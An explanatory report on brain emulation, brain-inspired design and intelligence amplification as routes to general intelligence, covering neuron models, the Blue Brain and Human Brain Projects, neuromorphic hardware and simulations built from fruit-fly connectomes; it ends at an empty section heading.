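# Reverse-Engineering the Brain and Amplifying Human Intelligence as Routes to General Intelligence

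## Brain copying, brain-inspired design, intelligence amplification and stand-alone AI

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The human brain has it, so several research programmes start there. Some try to copy a brain in software. Others look for the principles by which brains learn, then build machines that use them. Both depend on reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how its parts and their activity produce behaviour. Intelligence amplification, an older tradition, tries to raise what the human mind can achieve, using computers, implants or genetics. Most AI developers instead build stand-alone AI, which copies no particular brain and can work without a human partner.

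### Neurons, spikes and plasticity

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. A typical neuron has branching dendrites that collect signals, a cell body (soma) that combines them, and a long fibre (axon) that carries the output to other cells. The junction between two neurons is a synapse. A neuron in vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others, as Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues note in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook on the mathematics of neurons.

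A neuron's output is a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. All the spikes of a given neuron look alike, so only their number and timing carry information. At most vertebrate synapses, an arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and moves that cell's voltage slightly up (an excitatory synapse) or down (an inhibitory one). One excitatory spike adds roughly 1 millivolt. A neuron rests at about −65 millivolts and fires only when its voltage rises 20 to 30 millivolts above that, which takes about 20 to 50 input spikes within a short time.

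Synapses also strengthen or weaken depending on their history of spikes, and over longer periods connections grow and disappear. The brain learns through these changes, which are called plasticity. A model with fixed synapses can respond to a stimulus but cannot learn from it.

### Simple and detailed models of a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces all this to one equation and one rule. The equation is

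τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u₀ is its resting value, and du/dt is the speed at which the voltage changes. I(t) is the current flowing in at time t, from synapses or from an experimenter's electrode. R is the resistance of the membrane: the higher it is, the further a given current moves the voltage. The term −(u − u₀) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and pulls harder the further away it is. The time constant τ sets how fast a disturbance dies away, and in a typical neuron it is around 10 milliseconds. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the same textbook, derives the equation from a simple circuit. The membrane acts as a capacitor with a resistor beside it, and incoming current either charges the capacitor or leaks out through the resistor. (τ is the resistance times the capacitance.)

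The equation does not produce spikes itself, so the modeller adds a rule that when u reaches a threshold, the model records the time, counts one spike and resets u to a lower value. Suppose the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and a steady current would, without the rule, settle the voltage at 30 millivolts above rest. The voltage climbs from rest to the threshold in about 11 milliseconds, drops back to rest and climbs again, which gives about 90 spikes a second. With half the current, the voltage levels off at 15 millivolts above rest and the neuron never fires. The leak also makes timing matter. Twenty small inputs that can trigger a spike when they arrive together trigger none when spread over a second, because the effect of each has almost vanished before the next arrives.

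The model omits the changes in voltage and conductance that drive a real spike, as *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* points out. Because every reset erases the effect of earlier spikes, a steady current produces evenly spaced spikes indefinitely. Many real neurons slow their firing under steady input (adaptation) or fire in bursts, and *Neuronal Dynamics* lists the model's failure to reproduce these patterns among its limitations.

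Detailed models in the tradition of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley track ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, as these open and close with the voltage. The spike emerges from the equations, so the models need no threshold rule. The modeller can also divide the branching cell into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that a signal from a distant branch reaches the soma late and weakened. Gerstner, in *The Spike Response Model*, describes the resulting coupled nonlinear equations as difficult to analyse. They also take more computation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second for a mouse neuron, covering models with a single point and models with five compartments.

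Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a working copy needs. Gerstner and colleagues set aside glia, the brain's support cells, because they say glia aren't directly involved in processing information. Zanichelli and colleagues say that glia, hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) could all be necessary, and that only experiments can settle the question.

### Simulation and emulation

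Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail. A whole brain emulation does this for a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues apply "whole brain" only to models that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

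Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine its author's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

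Richer data should therefore narrow the gap, but Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that passive recordings from inside the brain are enough to close it. Different settings of a model can often reproduce the same recorded activity, so they want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what happens to the others.

The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" matters because a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with a real brain's wiring might reproduce the causal steps at the level of spikes and synapses while still being wrong about ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the amount of plasticity. On their scale for neurons, integrate-and-fire cells rank below cells with compartments. They also distinguish the kind of model from its quality, since a model can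 have everything an emulation requires and still predict the real brain badly.

### The three capabilities emulation needs

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity in the living animal, map its structure and run the resulting model. Electrodes detect individual spikes to the millisecond but sample only hundreds to a few thousand cells. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, covers far more cells but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. As of September 2025, no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

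Technicians map a brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy shows where a synapse is but very little about its chemistry, which helps determine how strongly the synapse acts.

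The modeller then has to turn the map into a working model. If recordings of neural activity exist, the modeller tunes the neurons and synapses until the model reproduces them, then tests it on activity not used in the tuning. Without recordings, the modeller must guess many of the settings from structure alone. The modeller can also have the model control a simulated or robotic body and compare the body's behaviour with the animal's.

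Mapping is likely to stay ahead of recording. Researchers can image fixed tissue over many years, but they can record from a living brain only for a limited time and to a limited depth. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings from the same brains remain partial. They propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the result to larger ones. This plan works only if the relation found in a worm or a fly also holds in a mammal.

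Brain-inspired design avoids some of these demands. An engineer who borrows a learning rule or a wiring pattern from the cortex does not need to get the other details right, and can judge the result by how well the machine performs. But someone still has to work out which features of the brain are worth borrowing, and a map of the brain does not show this.

### Intelligence amplification, from Ashby to Kurzweil

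The case for amplifying intelligence begins with a comparison to muscle. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, observed that the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but that the real advance came when James Watt's steam engine put natural sources of power at people's disposal. W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. He noted that a workman of his day commanded about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and that an intelligence-amplifier of the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. (IQ scores rank people against one another, so the figure is rhetoric.)

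Ashby's proposal treats intelligence as a matter of appropriate selection. Any random process can produce candidate answers, so the skill lies in rejecting the wrong ones. Ashby argued that a machine can do more than select what its designer built it to select, because selection can happen in two stages. If he chooses between two plumbers, that choice carries one bit of information. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice that carries 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify a goal, and a machine can search a much larger set of possibilities for something that meets it. Ashby had built a small example, the Homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at the centre.

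Ashby hoped to apply the method to social goals, such as keeping unemployment below 100,000 people. In his basic design, the machine tests candidate policies on the economy itself, so every policy it rejects would already have failed in practice. The design also leaves little room for a human partner, because the machine works alone once the designer has set the goal. His amplifier is therefore closer to stand-alone AI than its name suggests.

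In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers work on problems together. He had kept a log of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but the log suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would turn the hypotheses into testable models and do the clerical work in between. He wanted this to happen in conversation, fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking, at a time when a user might wait a week for an answer. Douglas Engelbart built a working system along related lines later in the decade.

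Licklider expected the human-computer partnership to be temporary and conceded that, in the distant future, machines would do the thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little significant military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500."

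In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: intelligent computers, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI. He reasoned that humans are already intelligent, so building on that should be easier than first finding out what we are and then reproducing all of it in machines.

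The argument assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. If training can produce intelligence that nobody has explained, amplification has much less of a head start. Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but he was not convinced, partly because enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought brain science into the same programme. A chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented reverse-engineering the human brain as the way to obtain the "software" of intelligence, and the book described the merger of technology with human intelligence as a coming epoch of history. He told Computerworld that data about the brain were doubling every year and that detailed mathematical models of a region could follow rather quickly once the data arrived. Annual doubling from 2008 to 2025 would mean growth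 of about 130,000-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which experiments can record from neurons rose about a hundredfold over that period. The two measures differ, since Kurzweil meant all the data gathered, but recording has clearly been the slower part. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that a shortage of suitable data still limits the models.

### Stand-alone AI

A stand-alone AI is an artificial system that engineers build and train without copying a particular brain, and that can work without a human partner. Large language models are the best-known kind. They run on artificial neural networks, whose units are named after neurons and loosely modeled on them. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. The usual designs do not simulate spikes or membranes, and their connections are not taken from a connectome. Training adjusts the weights step by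 step to reduce the network's errors on a large body of data. A system can therefore draw on neuroscience without being a brain copy. Its classification also depends on how it is used, so the same language model is stand-alone AI when it completes a task by itself and part of intelligence amplification when a person thinks with it.

### Which cases test which route

The Blue Brain Project and the European Human Brain Project were the most ambitious attempts at brain copying, and built detailed models of mammalian brain tissue. The fruit fly is a fairer test of the method because researchers have mapped its whole brain, and estimates for a human brain show how much further the method would have to scale. Stanford's Digital Brain Project and other models trained on brain recordings test whether predicting a brain's activity can substitute for copying its wiring. MICrONS, which mapped a cubic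 millimetre of mouse cortex, and the Thousand Brains Project test brain-inspired design. The evidence on intelligence amplification comes from people working with computers and AI assistants, brain implants, and embryo selection and gene editing, which would act on the brain before it forms.

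## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, 2005 to 2024

The Blue Brain Project set out to build biologically detailed digital copies of brain tissue, with a whole mouse brain as its target. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded it in 2005, and the Swiss government funded it until it closed at the end of 2024. Nobody had mapped the wiring of a mammal's cortex in 2005, so Markram's team measured a sample of neurons and used general rules to work out the rest.

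### Building a piece of rat cortex

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a little under a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex, in the region that receives touch from the hind leg in two-week-old rats. The team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of living tissue and stained them to reveal their shapes. Experts could classify 2,052 of the stained cells, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. From this sample and earlier reports, they identified 55 types of neuron by shape. They also injected currents into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns, such as bursting and stuttering. Combining shape with firing pattern produced 207 types.

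The team then filled a virtual block of tissue with neurons. They counted cells in stained samples and found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, above the 40,000 to 80,000 in earlier studies. At that density the block held about 31,000 neurons, which software placed layer by layer in the measured proportions. To add variety, the software made copies of the traced cells with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

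Each neuron was a Hodgkin-Huxley-type model divided into compartments, with up to 13 types of ion channel. An algorithm searched for the channel densities that made a model fire like the recorded cells. The team then tested the models on new stimuli and kept the roughly 40% that still behaved like real neurons.

The software determined the wiring from the neurons' shapes and positions. With all the cells in place, it found about 638 million points where one neuron's axon came close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. Real neurons connect at only a small share of such points, so the software discarded most of them. It removed some at random, then dropped pairs of neurons that touched in too few places, then removed more connections until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched that in real tissue. About 37 million synapses remained, or one in 17 of the original points,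 and they joined about 8 million pairs of neurons.

The team also had to set the strengths of the synapses. The 55 cell shapes allowed 1,941 plausible types of connection, and for the vast majority nobody had measured how strongly one cell acts on the other. Where data were missing, the team used averages for broad classes, such as excitatory cells acting on inhibitory ones. For ten connection types not used to calculate the averages, the model's responses had a moderate correlation of 0.6 with the measured ones.

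The block also lacked most of its input. Markram and colleagues estimated that neurons inside it form only a fifth of its synapses, and that fibres from elsewhere form the rest. With those included, the predicted total was 184 million synapses, against 182 million calculated from electron microscopy of similar tissue. The agreement supports the count but does not show that the right cells are connected.

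### What the simulation reproduced

The clearest success was a prediction about the effect of calcium. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice the calcium of a waking brain. At the higher level, the simulated neurons fired together in bursts about once a second. At the lower level, they fired irregularly and largely independently. The team then lowered the calcium around real slices and saw the same change.

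Markram and colleagues also compared the model with published recordings from living animals, without adjusting it to fit each recording. They imitated the flick of a whisker with a single pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as in anaesthetised rats. Fewer neurons reduced their firing in the model than in the animals. The model also contained "choristers", which fire along with the neurons around them, and "soloists", which do not, though the share of choristers was somewhat too high.

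These matches depended on the calcium level the team chose. The team ran all the comparisons near the level at which the circuit switches between joint and independent firing, and one of the matching patterns disappeared at a lower level. The model also did not reproduce the alternation between active and silent periods that experimenters see in living cortex.

Blue Brain's researchers later built a model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times the size of the 2015 one (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*). It reproduced the timing of responses in each layer more accurately, and activity spread from one area to the next as it does in animals. The team still inferred the local wiring from where neurons' branches overlapped, and fitted ten parameters that represented input from the rest of the brain.

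### From rat cortex to the Human Brain Project

Before the rat model appeared in print, Markram persuaded the European Union to back a much larger plan. The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 as one of the EU's first two "flagships", ten-year research programmes intended to strengthen European industry. Its backers promised €1 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a 2023 *Nature* article by Miryam Naddaf, Markram said the project would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

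The grant proposal emphasized computing infrastructure for brain research, with emulating what the brain can compute as something to achieve "ultimately". The project therefore had two goals from the start. Enough money and engineers could produce a shared infrastructure, but a cellular simulation of a human brain required data that nobody had. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

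The dispute broke out within a year. Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. In an open letter to the European Commission in July 2014, scientists called the project badly managed and partly off course and asked for a review. Scientific American puts the number of signatories at more than 150, while *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) puts it at several hundred. In Markram's view, some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

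A 27-member mediation committee recommended that the project set fewer, more achievable goals, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and award part of its budget through open competitions. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. From then on the project combined several kinds of brain model, many much less detailed than Markram's, and put increasing effort into shared tools and data.

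By the time it ended in September 2023, the Human Brain Project had involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. It had produced over 3,000 publications but had not simulated a human brain. Its funding totaled €607 million. Pipa and colleagues attribute all of it to the EU, while Scientific American attributes €406 million to the EU.

### Two assessments of the result

Naddaf interviewed scientists inside and outside the project, and many of them judged it by what it had added to the understanding of the brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told her, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who had signed the open letter and left, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. By contrast, John Ngai, who directs the equivalent American programme, defended gathering data without a grand hypothesis and called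 the project's online platform valuable. These interviews show what researchers had hoped for, but they can't measure the value of 3,000 publications.

The assessment by Pipa and colleagues, which the European Commission published in September 2024, is much more favourable. The five reviewers measured the project against its own formal objectives and those of the flagship programme, which gave infrastructure a central place. They report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using its platform or contributing to it. These figures measure adoption, which doesn't show that the platform helped explain how the brain thinks. The Commission chose reviewers who had taken part in earlier evaluations of the project, and they relied heavily on the project's own reports and on interviews with its members.

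The assessment was favourable overall, but the panel found that the early research on cognition rarely went beyond the state of the art, and that the work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented and had little direct impact on the intended applications. It also agreed with critics about the promise that had made the project famous, writing that the project's virtual brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition".

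Both accounts praise a detailed atlas of the human brain, with maps of about 200 areas, and a set of models for planning epilepsy surgery. The surgical models represent each brain region as a single unit with a few equations. Researchers link the regions using scans of the patient, then fit the model to recordings of the patient's seizures to find where they begin. Results from a trial with 356 patients were still pending when Pipa and colleagues finished writing in July 2024. Each model represents a particular person but is far too coarse to hold that person's memories.

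### Why the reconstruction did not think

The simulated piece of infant rat cortex was too small to be expected to think, but there are good reasons to doubt that the same method would eventually produce a mind even if it were applied to a whole brain.

Markram and colleagues combined measurements from many animals, and some from other regions of cortex, then had an algorithm draw connections partly at random. They generated seven versions of this average circuit, each with a different wiring diagram and nearly the same statistics. None copied an individual animal's wiring. This helps in studying typical cortical activity, because a result that appears in all seven versions does not depend on one particular wiring diagram. But a brain stores much of what it has learned in which neurons connect and how strongly, and averaging removes that information. In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*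 (2024), the Blue Brain Project acknowledged that its models capture average information and "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

Even the model's average wiring is uncertain. Isbister and colleagues rewired their large model so that certain inhibitory cells favoured certain targets, as electron microscopy had shown they do. The inhibitory neurons then received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach natural firing rates. Responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones. Predicting connections from touching branches had therefore missed wiring features that change how the circuit behaves.

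Because so many synapse strengths are unmeasured, a good match to recorded activity does not prove that the team's estimates are right. Human data are even scarcer. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a network of 3.5 million neurons that represents each area of one hemisphere by a millimetre-sized patch. The modellers filled gaps in the human data with patterns found in other species. The network's activity resembled resting brain activity in some respects after they strengthened the connections between areas.

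The rat model also had no body or goal, and the researchers judged it by whether its spikes resembled those of real tissue. In one experiment, they stimulated two places 150 micrometres apart and found that many individual neurons responded differently to each. The timing of the spikes carried information about which place had been stimulated, but the researchers had to extract it. Nothing in the circuit used that information to make a decision, and the circuit received no error signal indicating whether a response was useful.

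Finally, the 2015 model could not learn, because it left out long-term plasticity. It also omitted glia and neuromodulators. Blue Brain's researchers later developed models of plasticity, but a learning rule still needs experience to work on, just as an artificial neural network needs training, however good its design. A brain copy could skip this stage by taking its connection strengths from an animal that had already learned, or from one whose genes had built useful circuits before birth. That would require measuring the animal's connectome, and probably its synapse strengths, because sampling cannot provide them.

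Markram and colleagues wanted to show that sparse data could yield a model useful for studying cortical tissue. The calcium experiment supports that claim, so none of this makes the reconstruction a failed experiment in neuroscience. But there was no comparable evidence for the larger claim that the same approach could produce a working human brain in ten years.

### Neuromorphic chips

The Human Brain Project also worked on simulation speed. According to Pipa and colleagues, supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At five minutes per second, simulating a single day of brain activity would take 300 days, which makes most learning and development impractical to simulate. Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits work more like networks of neurons, offers a way to avoid this delay.

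The project supported two such systems, both begun under other programmes. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, connects a very large number of small digital processors through links designed to carry spikes. It updates its neurons every millisecond and runs in real time, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits in which physical voltages represent the voltages of neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it can simulate a day of activity in around nine seconds. The project paid for much of the software that opened both systems to outside researchers, and supported a second generation of each.

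SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a widely used model of a small cortical circuit in real time. Teams later matched it with newer supercomputers and graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Neuromorphic machines may still have an advantage where power is scarce or a reaction must be very fast. SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off of the Technical University of Dresden, sells the second-generation SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

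Faster chips can run a simulated childhood in a reasonable time, but speed was not yet the main obstacle to copying a brain. Researchers still did not know how the neurons should be connected. They have made more immediate use of the hardware for learning rules inspired by the brain. One such rule, e-prop, lets a network of spiking neurons learn from its errors without replaying its whole history, a step that standard training methods require.

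### EBRAINS and the Open Brain Institute

The Human Brain Project's main successor is EBRAINS, an online platform that gathers its atlases, data and simulation software. By September 2023 it had about 8,500 users from some 1,500 institutions. Its future was then uncertain because the European Commission had rejected a €38 million funding request that March. The Commission later reopened the competition and granted the money, to last until 2026. Pipa and colleagues noted that few of the project's developments in brain-inspired AI had reached the platform, so it serves neuroscientists and medical researchers more than anyone trying to build general intelligence.

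Blue Brain left behind more than 18 million lines of code. The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, opened in March 2025 to continue the project's approach. It offers virtual laboratories where researchers can build and simulate brain tissue. The Blue Brain Project presented these laboratories as a route to digital replicas of whole brains or parts of them, potentially for any species. In *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, the project reported that it had got as far as an initial draft of one part of the human brain.

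## The fruit fly: from a wiring diagram to a running model

The Blue Brain Project had to estimate how its neurons connected. Biologists have had the real wiring of one animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of its 302 neurons. They had traced the neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has a model that faithfully reproduces how those neurons work together. OpenWorm, an open project founded in 2011, is still building a simulation of the whole animal.

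The worm's map leaves out too much, including how strongly each synapse acts and, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits. Many worm neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and some release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) that the measured spread of signals through the worm differs from the spread predicted from its anatomy. Modellers also have few recordings to fill the gaps.

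The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, but a model of its brain is easier to test. Geneticists can breed flies in which light switches a single type of neuron on or off, and they already know what many of these types do. A modeller can therefore compare a simulated fly with a real one, cell type by cell type.

### How researchers make a fly connectome

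To map a fly, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals so that it shows up under the microscope, then follow the usual steps of slicing, electron microscopy, automated tracing and proofreading. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes this process for BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of one adult female. The team cut her brain and nerve cord into 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on film-coated tape for the microscope. Each pixel covers 4 by 4 nanometres, fine enough to show the packets of neurotransmitter inside a synapse.

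Artificial neural networks did the tracing. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), Google's account of its work on fly maps, describes one such method, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. For BANC, 155 proofreaders then corrected the software's errors over about three and a half years, doing 38.6 person-years of work in total. Other networks located the synapses and predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Modellers need that prediction to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

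The finished map still contains errors. BANC's synapse detector missed 22% of the real synapses in a test, and 13% of the synapses it reported were false. Many fine branches remain unattached to any known cell, so only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. The errors are worse in some regions. Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells, have an average of 37 outgoing synaptic links in BANC, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly's brain. A model that uses synapse counts as connection strengths inherits these errors.

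### From the brain to the whole nervous system

The FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses in one female. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that proofreading the map's first version took 33 person-years.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier brain map, and 125 million synapses. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Two neurons often share several synapses. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, counts about 25.6 million links from one neuron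 to another in the male map, so the average link has about five synapses.

The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, has around 20,000 neurons, including the motor neurons that drive the legs and wings. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. A map of the brain alone ends at the neck, so a modeller can see a descending neuron fire but cannot follow its signal to a leg muscle.

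The cord also controls much of the fly's movement. The BANC team estimated how strongly each neuron influences every other, and found that motor neurons are mainly influenced by sensors in the same part of the body. A leg's sensors act on that leg's muscles through short loops, which long-range neurons coordinate. The brain regions for learning and navigation supervise this system. A simulated brain without a cord therefore lacks much of the circuitry for walking.

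### One constant for the whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model with very few additions. They used 127,400 neurons from an early release of the map and made every one a leaky integrate-and-fire cell with identical settings. Two equations describe each cell:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

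dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the cell's voltage and v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts. The quantity g represents recent input from other neurons, and it fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

± n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses from that neuron to the cell. The sign is positive if the upstream neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires, returns to rest and stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds.

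A single spike has little effect in this model. Because g fades faster than v can respond, v rises by at most about a sixth of the jump in g. A resting cell needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which would take a single spike arriving through roughly 160 synapses. With about five synapses per connection, more than 30 upstream neurons would have to fire almost together to make the cell fire.

The team took nearly all the settings from earlier fly models and recordings. The exception was the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they chose so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive one motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They did not train the model on any task.

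### Tests on feeding and grooming

That motor neuron, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, when a hungry fly tastes sugar. The brain map includes both the taste neurons and MN9, so the model covers the whole path from taste to movement. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight made MN9 fire when the team stimulated them directly.

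The researchers then tested 106 cell types in living flies, using light to activate one type at a time. The model had predicted that activating 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 but could not block its response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both results.

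The grooming test shows how a simulation can improve on predictions made from the wiring diagram alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Judging by these counts, either group should activate it. In the model only the first did, and recordings from flies matched this result. When the team silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron too. Inhibition from those three neurons may therefore explain why the second group normally fails to activate it, but nobody had yet tested this in flies.

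To check that these results came from the wiring, Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths while keeping their overall distribution. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled wiring. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the real wiring, because the team had chosen the constant to produce this response.

Muñoz Arias later ran finer controls on the two maps that include the nerve cord. MN9 still fired normally when each connection was redirected to a random neuron of the same cell type as its original target. It fell almost silent when the synapse counts were shuffled, even though every neuron kept its partners. The feeding response therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but much less on which individual cells within a type connect.

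### How accurate the model was

Published accounts put the model's accuracy at either 91% or 95%. The paper's figure is 91%, the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. The 95% figure appears in a 2026 announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy." Shiu and colleagues never give that figure as the model's accuracy, but it may come from the experiment with 106 cell types, in which 101 predictions (95%) were correct.

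It was also easy to score well on that experiment, because only 14 of the 106 types extended the proboscis. Always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. Without these 106 predictions, the model's accuracy falls to 84%, which is a better guide to how well it handles harder questions. All these figures concern particular neurons in two well-studied circuits, and none measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

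Some of the model's errors probably come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no input changes nothing. In a living brain, many neurons fire all the time, and inhibiting one can make another more active. This probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which inhibits another inhibitory cell and triggers feeding in real flies. The model also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to work by releasing a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that the model leaves out.

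The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate, a neurotransmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, is inhibitory. When the team switched it to excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

### Training the missing values

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) handled the missing information differently. It modelled 64 cell types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The map fixed which neurons connected and by how many synapses. That left 734 unknown values to find, covering the properties of each cell type and the strength of a synapse between any two types.

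The researchers showed the network moving images and adjusted the unknown values until it could detect the motion, using the same methods that engineers use to train artificial neural networks. Although they did not fit the model to recordings of neurons, activity in the trained model agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of real fly neurons.

Many different networks could have learned to detect motion. The measured wiring ruled out most of them, and training on the task then supplied information that the wiring diagram lacked. This approach works only if the modeller knows what a circuit is for, which is fairly clear for motion detection but much less so for most of the central brain.

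Training can also make it hard to tell how much the wiring contributes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's whole-brain connectome as the layout of a controller for a simulated fly body, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. The controller learned from fewer examples than controllers with other layouts. This suggests the fly's wiring is a useful design, but not that a real fly's brain would control the body the same way, because training determined how the controller used its connections.

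### Eon Systems' virtual fly

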